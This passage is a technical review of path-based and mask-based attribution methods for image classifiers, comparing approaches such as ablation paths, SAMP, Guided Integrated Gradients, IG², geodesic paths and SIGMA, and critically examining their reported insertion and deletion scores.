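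Learning a path takes more computation than learning a single mask with the same search, because each step needs a classifier gradient for every mask. A path of 20 masks learned over 100 steps needs 2,000 gradients, while Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300. A coarse path may be enough for a heat map, though. Zhang and McMillan obtained insertion scores of 0.509 with three masks, 0.512 with five and 0.532 with nine. Their five-mask version took 1.58 seconds per picture, compared with 33.5 seconds for extremal perturbations on the same type of graphics card. A viewer who wants to watch the evidence disappear will still need more than three images.

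### Older methods as special cases

Sagemüller and Verdier observe that several existing methods are edge cases of the search for a path. The connection to Integrated Gradients follows from the retaining score. Take the uniform fade and raise the mask value of pixel i very slightly at every moment. The retaining score changes at the rate

(bᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + t(b − x)) dt

This is the Integrated Gradients attribution of pixel i with its sign reversed. Integrated Gradients is therefore equivalent to the first gradient step in optimizing an ablation path, averaged over time, before any smoothing or projection. Later steps recompute the gradient using the updated masks.

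The blackbird problem partly remains. A pixel that has the same colour in the photograph and the baseline has zero gradient, so the gradient can't determine when to replace it. But smoothing ties the pixel to its neighbours, so a black feather beside an informative edge may stay in the path as long as the edge does.

A pixel ranking is another special case of an ablation path. Any attribution map defines a path that replaces the lowest-ranked pixels first and uses only mask values of 0 and 1. If the insertion test uses the same baseline, the retaining score of this path equals the map's insertion score, because insertion follows the same path in reverse. Replacing the highest-ranked pixels first gives the deletion score, which is 1 minus the dissipating score. An algorithm that learns a retaining path therefore directly optimises a soft version of the insertion score, so a high insertion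 score is weaker independent evidence for its explanation.

Reducing the path to a single mask requires dropping the constant-speed condition. The path then jumps from the photograph to the mask, stays there for almost the whole time, and jumps to the baseline at the end. Its retaining score is the class score of that one blended image, so single-mask methods need an area penalty or a fixed area. An extremal perturbation that keeps 5% of the picture corresponds to the mask at t = 0.95, optimised without regard to the rest of the path.

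### Turning a path into one heat map

Most comparisons between attribution methods require a single heat map, so a path of masks has to be condensed into one. One way is to average the masks over time and subtract the result from 1, which gives the share of the path during which each pixel remains visible. Another uses only the mask at the decision boundary. A third integrates gradients along the path, as on any integration path, and credits each pixel with the change in class score that occurs as that pixel is replaced.

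These are the results for the retaining path in the bee example, which removes D, C, B and then A:

| Region | Share of stages visible | Last mask before the label changes | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (abdomen) | 1.00 | kept | 0.5 |
| B (wings) | 0.75 | replaced | 0.3 |
| C (flower) | 0.50 | replaced | 0 |
| D (sky) | 0.25 | replaced | 0 |

The average preserves the order but not the amounts. It gives the flower half as much weight as the abdomen, although the classifier ignores the flower. The mask at the boundary identifies the region that decides the label, but it loses the order and the wings' contribution. The drops in probability add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1, so they satisfy completeness. They also depend on the path. On the dissipating path, the abdomen gets 0.7 and the wings get 0.1.

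The boundary mask is simple to choose only when the label changes once. If it changes several times, the label disappears and then returns as the path replaces more of the picture. This may happen because the region just replaced counted against the class, or because the new blend happens to resemble the class. One can average the masks at all the crossings or choose a single crossing. The last crossing of a retaining path gives the smallest region on that path sufficient for the label, while the first crossing of a dissipating path gives the smallest region on that path whose loss changes the label. Averaging hides disagreement between the crossings, so the separate masks are worth inspecting too.

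If the classifier assigns the label to the photograph but not to the baseline, a continuous path between them must cross the boundary at least once. If a path never crosses it, there is a problem with one of the endpoints. The baseline may still have the label, which can easily happen with blur. It then fails to represent missing information, and it is better to change it. Or the classifier may never have chosen the requested class, for instance because the user asked about a cat in a photograph labelled "dog". There is then no decision to explain, but the average mask or the changes in class score can still show which regions support "cat".

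### Comparison with existing methods

According to Sagemüller and Verdier, ablation paths are competitive with earlier methods on existing benchmarks, offer more detail, and make an explanation easier to check. Competitive performance alone wouldn't justify the extra computation for someone who needs only a heat map, so the main reason to learn a path is the added detail.

Zhang and McMillan compared a sequence of masks directly with a single mask, though only with their own algorithm, and learning several areas together helped only modestly. When they replaced the nested sequence with one mask and an area penalty, the best insertion score across the weights they tried fell from 0.512 to 0.464. The deletion score was also slightly worse, at 0.147 against 0.117.

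### Suspiciously high path scores

A retaining score close to 1 can also be a warning, because it means the classifier still confidently predicts the class when the baseline has replaced almost the entire photograph. In the bee example, no order of whole regions can score above 0.825. If an algorithm that could choose individual pixels returned a score of 0.95, we should suspect that its masks had created a pattern the classifier mistakes for a bee.

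The maximum score for a real photograph is unknown, so one can't set a cutoff and reject every score above it. It makes more sense to learn the path at several smoothing widths and compare the scores.

If a score drops sharply after slight smoothing, it probably depended on fine patterns in the mask, since a few pixels of blur should barely affect a region the size of a bee's abdomen. As with single masks, however, smoothing can remove fine but real evidence and leave coarse artefacts in place.

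### High scores through other features

Zhang and McMillan examined what happens inside a classifier when an algorithm optimises nested masks for the class score without a safeguard of this kind. They did not test ablation paths, but their algorithm, Ensemble Quantile Optimization, solves much the same problem. It first learns a mask that keeps 10% of the picture, then masks that keep 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, each including everything the previous one kept. The search maximises the logit, while the insertion and deletion scores use the probability.

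On 3,000 ImageNet pictures, this algorithm had an insertion score of 0.729 with the classifier VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50. The best scores among eleven established methods were 0.487 and 0.566. Such a gain in insertion score would usually be taken as a large advance in faithfulness, but the same maps also had the worst deletion scores of all the methods tested. Unlike in the bee example, reversing a path that retained the class very well did not give a path that removed it well.

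To see which internal features supported the prediction, the researchers looked for the classifier's most important *channels*, groups of units that respond to the same feature at different places in the image. They switched channels off one at a time until the probability for the original photograph had fallen by half. With those channels still off, they measured the insertion score again. The nested masks kept 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison kept 36% to 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 had almost no effect on any method's score.

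The nested masks had therefore produced the right label largely through features that did not support it in the complete photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this *pathway rerouting*. For a retaining path, it is the counterpart of an adversarial mask that makes a label disappear.

In another test, the researchers replaced the photograph with an entirely black image and ran the algorithm once for each of 999 classes. The image contained no evidence to reveal, so the masks could only arrange black against a second flat colour. The six networks still assigned the requested class in 93% to 100% of cases. If the search is sufficiently unconstrained, the mask itself can therefore form a pattern that a network classifies as almost any class.

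Randomly changing the fill colour at every step, as in the main comparison, did not prevent high scores through other features. The effect also persisted when blur replaced the flat fill in both the search and the test, with the unconstrained algorithm scoring 0.888 on VGG16, compared with 0.628 for a constrained version.

The constrained version uses a filter called ClipGrad. At each gradient step, the filter compares every internal activation with its value for the original photograph and sets to zero any part of the gradient that would move the activation further from that value. With the strictest form of ClipGrad, the black image produced the requested class in at most 0.1% of cases. The insertion scores fell to 0.512 on VGG16 and 0.590 on ResNet50. The algorithm lost more than three-quarters of its lead over extremal perturbations, which suggests that most of this lead had come from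 rerouting.

ClipGrad seems much less suitable for dissipating paths. When Zhang and McMillan combined it with a search that optimised deletion, the maps scored only 0.145 on insertion and a very poor 0.489 on deletion. This is probably because a dissipating path has to move activations away from their original values, and the filter blocks those moves.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to Sagemüller and Verdier's smoothed paths. The unconstrained maps were extremely fragmented. Among the top 20% of pixels in each map, the largest connected patch contained on average only 2.4% of the selected pixels, compared with 76% under the strict filter. Smoothing over a few pixels would probably have removed much of this pattern. Extremal perturbations, which use smooth masks and no ClipGrad, kept only 37% of their insertion score on VGG16 and 41% on ResNet50 after the important channels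 were turned off. Smoothness may therefore give considerable protection, but the channel test would have to be run on ablation paths to show whether it is enough.

The channel test also has limits. Replacing any part of a photograph changes the network's internal activations, and no threshold defines how much change makes an explanation wrong. On DeiT-Small, a transformer network, an equivalent test with image patches did not separate the unconstrained masks (45%) from two established methods (47% and 46%). The black-image test still distinguished the unconstrained masks, at 99.5% compared with 0.1% for the filtered version.

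### Later work

The main contribution of Sagemüller's doctoral thesis, *Paths towards reliable explainability* (2024), is ablation paths, which it presents as a way for people to inspect an explanation and assess its faithfulness. The thesis also proposes attributing the decision to features found by SIFT, a classical technique that locates distinctive spots in an image and describes their surroundings. Sagemüller argues that this can be more useful than a heat map, which shows only locations.

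Other researchers seem to have reached the same idea independently more often than they have built on it. Zhang and McMillan do not cite ablation paths. Møller and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised insertion or deletion curves directly, although the retaining and dissipating scores do this for soft masks. Their method trains a network to rank all the pixels in one pass. Each training step picks a random number of pixels to keep and rewards the network if the highest-ranked ones preserve the classifier's output. The random sizes cover the whole curve on average, so no step has to evaluate a complete path. Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency As A Schedule*, learn one ranking for each photograph and derive masks of every area from it, so the masks are nested.

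## Building the path from a ranking of pixels

Singh and Namboodiri learn one map that gives each pixel an importance value, and calculate the mask for every step of the path from it instead of storing each mask separately. They call this map a schedule because its values determine when each pixel appears. If the masks are all-or-nothing, a schedule contains the same information as an ablation path. With soft masks, an ablation path has a little more freedom, because it can fade one pixel halfway and leave it there while it replaces another completely.

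### One map and many thresholds

Write sᵢ for the importance of pixel i and t for a threshold. The mask replaces this share of the pixel:

mᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(sᵢ − t))

This S-shaped function, a *sigmoid*, is close to 0 when the importance is far above the threshold and close to 1 when it is far below. Suppose the map gives the bee's abdomen a value of 3, the wings 1, the flower −1 and the sky −3. The mask values are then 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95 at t = 0, and 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99 at t = 2. Raising the threshold raises every mask value, so a replaced pixel can't return, and whatever is visible at a small area stays visible at a larger one. Multiplying all the importance values by ten would make the masks at t = 0 almost all-or-nothing, so the search can also adjust how sharp the masks are.

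The algorithm uses 20 masks, with thresholds chosen so that the visible area is 5%, 10% and so on up to the whole image. It solves for these thresholds again whenever the map changes. Singh and Namboodiri measure area by averaging the squares of the visible shares, so a half-visible pixel counts as a quarter. The algorithm adds up the logits of the 20 blended images and adjusts the map by gradient descent to raise the sum. It can instead lower the sum for the reversed masks, or do both at once. Doing both resembles the contrastive score of an ablation path.

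This loss needs no area penalty because changing the map doesn't change the masks' areas. Adding the same amount to every importance value shifts all the thresholds by that amount and leaves the masks unchanged. One pixel can appear earlier only if others appear later. How to make the map smooth is still a design choice. Singh and Namboodiri blur the map to prevent adversarial patterns and then sharpen its edges.

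The method is simpler than learning 20 masks, but it runs the classifier at least as often. Learning 20 masks for an ImageNet photograph, at 800 steps each, requires 16,000 gradients.

### Regions that matter only in company

Singh and Namboodiri describe the nesting as a built-in assumption that an important region remains important when more of the picture is visible. The earlier example violates this assumption, because the abdomen was the best single region but the wings and flower were the best pair. Even when the assumption holds, a ranking may not show how regions work together.

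Suppose two classifiers both give "bee" a probability of 0.9 for the abdomen and wings together, 0.6 for the abdomen alone and 0.1 for neither. For the wings alone, the first gives 0.4 and the second 0.1. The wings therefore always add 0.3 in the first classifier, but in the second they add it only when the abdomen is also visible. Both classifiers have the same best ranking and the same probabilities along the path, because no mask on it shows the wings without the abdomen. One of the reversed masks does, so someone who inspects both sets of scores could notice the difference, but it doesn't appear in the map.

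### Tests on small images

Singh and Namboodiri tested the schedule on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They compared it with four gradient-based methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM) on two networks, ResNet8 and VGG16. For each method they reported the insertion score, the deletion score and the difference between them.

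The schedule was best in 15 of the 18 comparisons. On CIFAR-100 with VGG16, it scored 0.677 on insertion and 0.151 on deletion, while the next best results were 0.574 and 0.183.

All three losses were on MNIST. With ResNet8, the schedule ranked fourth of five on insertion, scoring 0.663 to Integrated Gradients' leading 0.738. Its difference score of 0.463 was slightly below Guided Backpropagation's 0.476. With VGG16, it ranked third on insertion with 0.808, and Integrated Gradients again led with 0.899. Singh and Namboodiri don't explain these losses, but perhaps a smoothed map can't follow thin pen strokes as closely as a gradient calculated pixel by pixel.

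The schedule had an advantage in these tests because it was the only method that optimised insertion and deletion directly. The tests used hard masks and a different fill from the search, which makes them somewhat more independent of it. The lack of any other mask-learning method in the tests is a more serious problem. Singh and Namboodiri compare the schedule with extremal perturbations only by eye, on ImageNet photographs, so their numbers don't show whether a schedule is better than a single learned mask.

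They also use schedules to explain a network's internal features, by looking for the order of pixels that restores those features fastest. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, both animals influenced an earlier layer of VGG16, while the cat's influence faded in layers closer to the output. This is only an illustration, but such schedules may help show where a network discards information.

### SAMP and the concentration rule

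A ranking can also supply an integration path, on which the pixels change in order from baseline to input. This requires a rule for choosing the order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, propose the *Concentration Principle*, under which the best path is the one whose attributions have the highest variance:

Var(A) = (1/d) × Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)²

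Here d is the number of pixels and Ā is their average attribution. If three features share a total attribution of 1, the rule selects 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (variance 0.069) over 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (variance 0.002).

The SAMP (Salient Manipulation Path) method considers only paths that change a fixed number of pixels at each step and change every pixel exactly once. Without this restriction, there would be no best path. In the two-pixel classifier x₁ × x₂, for example, every lap around the edge of the square adds 1 to one pixel's attribution and subtracts 1 from the other's, so more laps would always increase the variance.

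The number of possible orders is still enormous. For a 28 × 28 picture that changes one pixel at a time, it has more than 1,900 digits. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that the running total of the attributions behaves like *Brownian motion*, a continuous random walk. Before one takes the known total into account, each pixel's attribution is then an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and some variance σ. Fixing the total makes the attributions depend on each other, but the covariance between any two is only −σ/d. As this is tiny for a large image, the researchers treat the attributions as independent and maximise them one after another. At each step, SAMP

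1. calculates the gradient at the current image,
2. multiplies it, for each unchanged pixel, by the change that pixel has yet to make,
3. moves the pixels with the largest products to their final values, and
4. credits them with those products.

I find this justification weak.

Each covariance is small, but each pixel has d − 1 of them, and together they exactly cancel the pixel's variance. The assumption also describes random paths, whereas in a real classifier, changing one pixel of a wing can alter the gradients of neighbouring pixels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly analysed how close SAMP comes to the best path, and they describe the concentration rule as a heuristic in their conference slides.

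An improved version, SAMP++, limits the size of each step so completeness holds more closely, and averages each gradient with earlier ones so the search is less likely to get stuck. By default, it follows one path towards the photograph and another towards the baseline, then adds the resulting maps.

### Concentration as evidence of faithfulness

The two-pixel classifier is a counterexample to the idea that a more concentrated attribution is more faithful. The straight line's equal split has a variance of 0, while the corner routes, which give one pixel all the credit, have a variance of 0.25. The rule therefore selects a corner route even though the two pixels play identical roles. It also doesn't determine which pixel should get the credit. Both gradients are 0 at the black baseline, so SAMP has to break the tie arbitrarily.

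*IG2* (2024) gives a less symmetrical example, max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 3). The straight line assigns the whole change of 3 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, which the paper describes as counterintuitive. SAMP would do the same, because only x₁ has a gradient at the baseline. If x₂ changes first, however, it receives 2 and x₁ receives 1. Assigning everything to x₁ therefore doesn't show that x₂ alone could have produced most of the score.

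Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the axioms of path attribution keep SAMP from simply maximizing variance. They show that SAMP gives consistent attributions for a model that counts blue pixels, but this test can't reveal a bad choice of path, because a count is additive and every path gives the same attributions. They also observe that attributions scatter over object and background when the classifier has low confidence. This is more relevant, since it suggests that SAMP doesn't make every map look equally clear, but it rests on a few example pictures.

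On 100 ImageNet photographs, SAMP++ did better than eleven other methods on both insertion and deletion. Its insertion score was 1.116, compared with 0.898 for the best of the others, and its deletion score was 0.145, compared with 0.167. These scores are logits divided by the logit of the complete photograph, so an insertion score above 1 means that partly replaced pictures had higher logits than the originals on average. As with a suspiciously high retaining score, this may be due to either distracting surroundings or patterns that the search created.

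Much of the advantage came from matching the path to the test:

| Path used for the attributions | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the photograph only | 1.330 | 0.199 |
| Towards the baseline only | 0.659 | 0.108 |
| Both | 1.056 | 0.159 |

The baseline also affected the insertion score. The score was 1.130 when the path towards the photograph started from blur, as the insertion test does. It was between 0.681 and 0.779 when the path started from black, white or noise, which is below Grad-CAM's 0.897. The concentration rule was the same in every case, so it can't explain these differences.

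On MNIST, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also used μFidelity, which measures how well the attributions of random groups of pixels predict the effect of replacing them. SAMP++ scored 0.461 and Integrated Gradients 0.453, so the more concentrated maps of SAMP++ were hardly better at predicting this effect.

A clear map may not depend much on what the classifier learned. *Feature salience* (2026) compared models trained under different relationships between a feature and the label, and found no notable change in how attributions were distributed. Most of the methods it tested produced maps that closely resembled the output of an edge filter, which doesn't use the model. Concentration on an object's outline is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, especially when the method optimises for concentration.

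### Greedy rankings of regions

Other researchers divide the photograph into a few dozen regions and rank those instead of pixels. *Less is More* (2024) starts with nothing visible and repeatedly adds the region that raises a score the most. It justifies this greedy search by *submodularity*, or diminishing returns, meaning that adding a region to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller set within that one. If the score also never falls as regions are added, a greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

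Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that this guarantee doesn't apply to the score such methods usually optimise. Write U for the set of all regions, X for the visible ones and G for the class score. The search score is

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X)

F is high for regions that are sufficient to produce the class score and whose removal lowers it. Adding region e to an empty picture raises F by G(e) − G(∅) + G(U) − G(U without e), and adding e when everything else is visible raises F by the same amount. If F is submodular, the gain from adding e never increases as more regions become visible. Since the first and last gains are equal, every gain in between must be equal too. F can therefore be submodular only if it is additive, in which case there are no interactions to search for.

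Greedy search may still work well. The removal term helps with regions that matter only together. Adding one half of an essential pair alone doesn't raise the score, but removing either half from the full image lowers it. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) argues that diminishing returns hold approximately in practice, which is enough for a useful order.

However, the search requires many classifier runs. With 64 regions, it evaluates 64 candidates, then 63, and so on, for a total of 2,080 evaluations with two runs each. PhaseWin discards weak candidates early and compares all the remaining regions only occasionally. On the classifier ResNet-101, it reduced the runs from about 4,080 to 1,750, but the insertion score fell from 0.841 to 0.804.

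### Small masks instead of full rankings

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that many users need only a small set of evidence, and that the best set of k regions is not necessarily the top k of a greedy ranking. They propose two methods, CoPAIR and TRACE.

CoPAIR tests for interactions between regions before it begins a greedy search. It merges 64 regions into about 16 larger groups, tests each group separately, and then tests pairs of the most promising groups. The best pair usually becomes the starting point. CoPAIR keeps the top-ranked regions that together reach 80% of the pair's score and returns the rest to the pool. It still produces a full ranking, but the ranking starts with regions chosen for their joint effect.

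TRACE searches directly for a mask that shows exactly k regions. For k = 8, there are about 4.4 billion such masks. TRACE draws 32 random masks, keeps the seven with the highest class scores and makes their regions more likely in the next draw. After five rounds, it returns the best mask it has drawn, which may not be the best possible. A greedy search can start from this mask.

The researchers compared these starting points on photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly. One classifier was a conventional ResNet-101, and another was a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions:

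| Classifier | Search | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| ResNet-101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 |
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| CLIP RN101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 |

Greedy search seems to miss very little on the conventional classifier. The gains are larger on CLIP, but the deletion score gets worse on both classifiers. On a larger CLIP model, TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868. Starting from random regions lowered the score in a smaller test on that model, so the gain came from choosing the regions well.

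The best masks of different sizes also overlapped only partly. The four highest-ranked regions of an eight-region mask included on average 43% of the regions in the separately learned four-region mask, compared with about 6% expected by chance. This fits the argument that good small masks need not lie inside good larger ones, but some of the mismatch may come from TRACE's random search. Comparing two runs with the same k would show how much the random search contributes.

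Gu, Wang and colleagues then tested small masks on multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. In cases where a model had wrongly answered whether an object was present, they looked for regions that would produce the correct answer when shown alone. A single TRACE mask corrected 94.4% of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% of 300 cases for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with about 165 model runs per case. Full greedy rankings corrected 99.3% for both models, but needed more than 4,000 runs.

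For this task, a small mask achieves nearly as much with about one twenty-fifth of the computation. Greedy rankings corrected more cases, so the result doesn't show that they miss the necessary evidence, although a ranking could try many mask sizes while TRACE had one attempt. A corrected answer also doesn't prove that the model had relied on the hidden regions when it made the mistake. TRACE searches for the mask that best supports the correct answer, and that mask could work by creating a new pattern.

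## Paths and baselines shaped by the classifier

SAMP uses the classifier's gradients to choose which pixels to change next, so that the attribution is concentrated. Other methods change the integration path to reduce the speckle often seen in Integrated Gradients maps, where credit is scattered over background that seems irrelevant to the label. They try to avoid the images that produce the speckle, replace the baseline, or both.

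### Guided Integrated Gradients

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the speckle to the straight line. In one of the paper's examples, the class score hardly changes over the last 70% of the line, yet the gradients there remain large. This can happen because a score can be flat along the line and steep in many other directions. The pixels' contributions then cancel in the total, but each one remains in its own pixel's attribution. Gradients at different points on the line also tend to be similar, so a pixel's contributions don't average out over the line.

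An ideal path would minimise the total credit and blame that it hands out:

N(γ) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t)| dt

By completeness, N can't be smaller than the difference in class score between the two ends. Finding the best path would require knowing the classifier's output for every possible image, so Kapishnikov and colleagues use a greedy rule instead. Starting from the baseline, the algorithm

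1. calculates the gradient at the current image,
2. selects the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients,
3. moves only those pixels towards their values in the photograph, and
4. credits each of them with its gradient times its change.

The path ends when every pixel has reached its final value. Each pixel moves in one direction only, so the blackbird problem remains.

Guided Integrated Gradients keeps completeness, assigns zero attribution to pixels that the classifier ignores, and returns the same map for any two networks with the same outputs. It also treats two pixels alike if they have identical roles and values, because their gradients are equal and they move together along the path. However, it loses linearity. With Integrated Gradients, the map for the average of two classifiers is the average of their maps, but this need not hold for Guided Integrated Gradients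 because each classifier has its own path.

The method needs about as many gradients as Integrated Gradients (200 in the experiments), but each step depends on the previous one, so a graphics card can't process the steps for one photograph in parallel.

Numerical error can also distort the attributions. In the earlier example, max(x₁, x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 3), the rule first raises x₂ to 1, which doesn't change the score. It then follows the ridge where x₁ = x₂ − 1 in small alternating steps, always moving the pixel whose gradient is 0 when the step begins. A program that uses the gradient at the start of each step therefore assigns no credit while the score rises from 0 to 2, and its attributions sum to 1 instead of 3. Smaller steps don't reduce the error. Real networks should be less extreme because thousands of pixels move at once, but the rule still favours steps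 whose starting gradient underestimates the change in score.

On ImageNet photographs and an Inception network, agreement with human annotations was 0.655 for Integrated Gradients and 0.712 for the guided path, where 0.5 is chance. Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran each method around closed loops, from a photograph through two random images and back. Each pixel's attribution averages zero over all possible loops, so they treated zero as the correct value. The guided path's squared error was between a fifth and just over a quarter of the straight line's. Any method that produces smaller attributions will do well on this test, so it is less independent than it looks.

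Forcing the path through *anchors*, which are evenly spaced images on the straight line, keeps it closer to that line. With 20 anchors, agreement with the annotations was 0.696. A measure similar to the insertion score improved from 0.516 without anchors to 0.546 with them, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.499.

### IG² and a baseline from another class

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, let the classifier shape both the path and the baseline. Their method begins with a reference photograph from another class, for example a gorilla when the input is a Doberman. It then changes the Doberman picture step by step, so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer approach those for the gorilla:

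x ← x − η × g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of ‖h(x) − h(r)‖²

Here h stands for those activations, r for the reference and η for the length of a step. On ImageNet the search takes 500 steps. Its final image, still a perturbed Doberman, becomes the baseline. The method then adds up the gradients of the Doberman score along the same sequence of images. A pixel receives a large attribution only if it strongly affects both the class score and the similarity to the reference, which is why the name refers to a squared gradient. A black pixel can also receive credit, because the search can change it.

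Completeness holds, as it does for any integration path. Zhuo and Ge also claim symmetry and invariance to how a network is built, but they have to extend both definitions to the internal layer. Two networks with the same outputs but different second-to-last layers can therefore receive different attribution maps.

Building the path takes as many gradients as integrating along it, and the method averages over about ten references, so it needs roughly 20 times as many gradients as Integrated Gradients.

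On ImageNet, IG² had an insertion score of 0.656, compared with 0.476 for Integrated Gradients and 0.545 for the guided path. Its deletion score was 0.115, compared with 0.205 and 0.212. To separate the effect of the new baseline from that of the new path, Zhuo and Ge compared them on pictures of faulty semiconductor wafers:

| Path | Baseline | Agreement with annotations | Insertion score | Deletion score |
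|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | From the IG² search | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| IG² path | From the IG² search | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

The new baseline accounts for nearly all of the gain in agreement and most of the gain in deletion, while the path accounts for most of the gain in insertion. Someone who mainly wants the map to cover the right region could keep the straight path.

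Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that the search uses the same optimisation as an adversarial attack, though an attack keeps the change too small to notice. They argue that their end image lies close to real pictures of the other class, but the search only brings it close in the network's activations, and an image can match those without resembling a real picture.

### Geodesic paths

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, return to the idea of avoiding steep regions and give it a geometric form. They measure the length of a path by how much the class score changes along it:

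L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

The shortest path under this measure is a *geodesic*, and Geodesic Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along it. Salek and Enguehard approximate it in two ways. For data with few features, they sample thousands of points, link each to its nearest neighbours, and weight every link by its length times the average size of the gradient along it. A standard route-finding algorithm then finds the route from baseline to input with the lowest total weight.

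For photographs, they start with the straight line and learn how far each image on it should deviate. The loss penalises both distance from the line and the size of the gradient. (The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would attract the path to steep regions, but the text describes a penalty.)

Neither procedure exactly minimises L. Crossing a steep region adds nothing to L as long as the score stays constant, but both procedures penalise any path that enters one. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the version for photographs is a heuristic.

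They justify geodesics with a new axiom, *no-cancellation completeness*. It requires the absolute attributions to add up to the absolute difference in class score, so that large positive and negative attributions can't offset each other. Their main theorem is that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is a geodesic.

The theorem can't be right as stated. Take the score F = 2x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Because F is additive, every path attributes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The absolute values add up to 3, but the score changes by only 1, so every path violates the axiom. This includes the straight line, which is a geodesic here because the score never falls along it. The proof assumes that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient, but here a path in that direction, (2, −1), would never reach the input. The axiom is also a questionable goal. The second pixel counts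 against the class, so a map without cancellation would be wrong.

Salek and Enguehard tested the methods on 100 photographs and a ConvNeXt network by masking the top-ranked pixels and measuring the fall in class probability, where a larger fall is better. Averaged over different amounts of masking, the fall was 0.27 for the geodesic path, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for the guided path, but they report no confidence intervals. In a picture of black jets, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigned the jets little importance. The geodesic map highlighted them because its path can change black pixels along the way.

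The method took about 14 minutes on one photograph, compared with about 5 seconds for the guided path and 1 second for Integrated Gradients. Any exact path between the same endpoints still satisfies the usual axioms for path methods, including completeness, except, again, linearity.

### SIGMA

SIGMA, which Henry, Ruget and colleagues introduce in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, needs neither a baseline nor a reference. It starts from the photograph and lowers the probability of its class until almost nothing is left. At each step, the algorithm

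1. draws a random pattern Δ that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel,
2. runs the classifier on x + cΔ and x − cΔ, where c is a small number,
3. moves the image to x − a × Δ × (F(x + cΔ) − F(x − cΔ)) / 2c, where a sets the step size, and
4. calculates the gradient at the new image, scales it so that its entries add up to the drop in probability, and adds the result to the map.

It stops when the probability falls below 1%. Each step moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, so the movement shows little about which pixels matter, and that information comes from the gradients instead.

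Completeness holds here because of the scaling in the fourth step. The map isn't a path integral, since a pixel's share doesn't depend on how far that pixel moved. This avoids the blackbird problem, but the scaling creates another. For the score x₁ − x₂, the gradient entries are 1 and −1, which add up to 0, so the scaling would have to divide by zero. If the entries of a real gradient nearly cancel, the scaling can make that step dominate the map. If their sum is negative while the probability falls, the scaling reverses every sign. Henry and colleagues also claim symmetry, but random noise changes two identical pixels differently, so the pixels' shares can differ in a single run.

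Each step takes two classifier runs and one gradient. The number of steps varies, and the researchers average seven random paths per photograph.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SIGMA scored 0.60 with ResNet50 on a measure similar to the insertion score, compared with 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, 0.58 for the guided path and 0.59 for IG². With a vision transformer, it scored 0.75, just below Integrated Gradients at 0.76. The results on specialised images varied more. SIGMA's highest-ranked point lay inside the region marked by radiologists in 58% of lung scans, compared with 94% for Integrated Gradients. In X-rays of baggage, the figures were 58% for SIGMA and 23% for Integrated Gradients.

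The path's final images look like noisy versions of the original. A person still recognises the goldfish, but the classifier labels it a loggerhead turtle or a shark. The network's internal representations of these images aren't close to those of real turtles or sharks either. Henry and colleagues describe the images as adversarial and use them to retrain classifiers, which made one network more robust to noise and attacks. But this also means that the path ends at a weakness of the classifier, with most of the evidence for "goldfish" still visible. The map therefore shows where the classifier is sensitive as noise lowers its confidence, which may differ from what made it confident in the first place.

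### Learning the baseline

One can also keep the path straight and learn where it should start. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025) observe in *BEE* that different tests of explanations favour different baselines, and train an algorithm to choose one for a given test. It selects among five types: a constant, a blurred copy, uniform noise, noise centred on the image, and examples from the training data. BEE applies these baselines to the network's internal activations as well as to the pixels.

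During training, a small auxiliary network summarises the photograph, and BEE uses this summary to estimate how well each type of baseline will do. It picks the most promising type, with some randomness so that it also tries the others, then draws a baseline of that type, computes a map and scores the map on the chosen test. A good score makes BEE more likely to pick the same type for similar photographs. After training, BEE draws several baselines for each new photograph, computes their maps at several layers, and returns the map with the best score.

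BEE may not satisfy completeness, because it combines activations and gradients more generally than the path integral does. The number of gradients grows with the number of baselines and layers.

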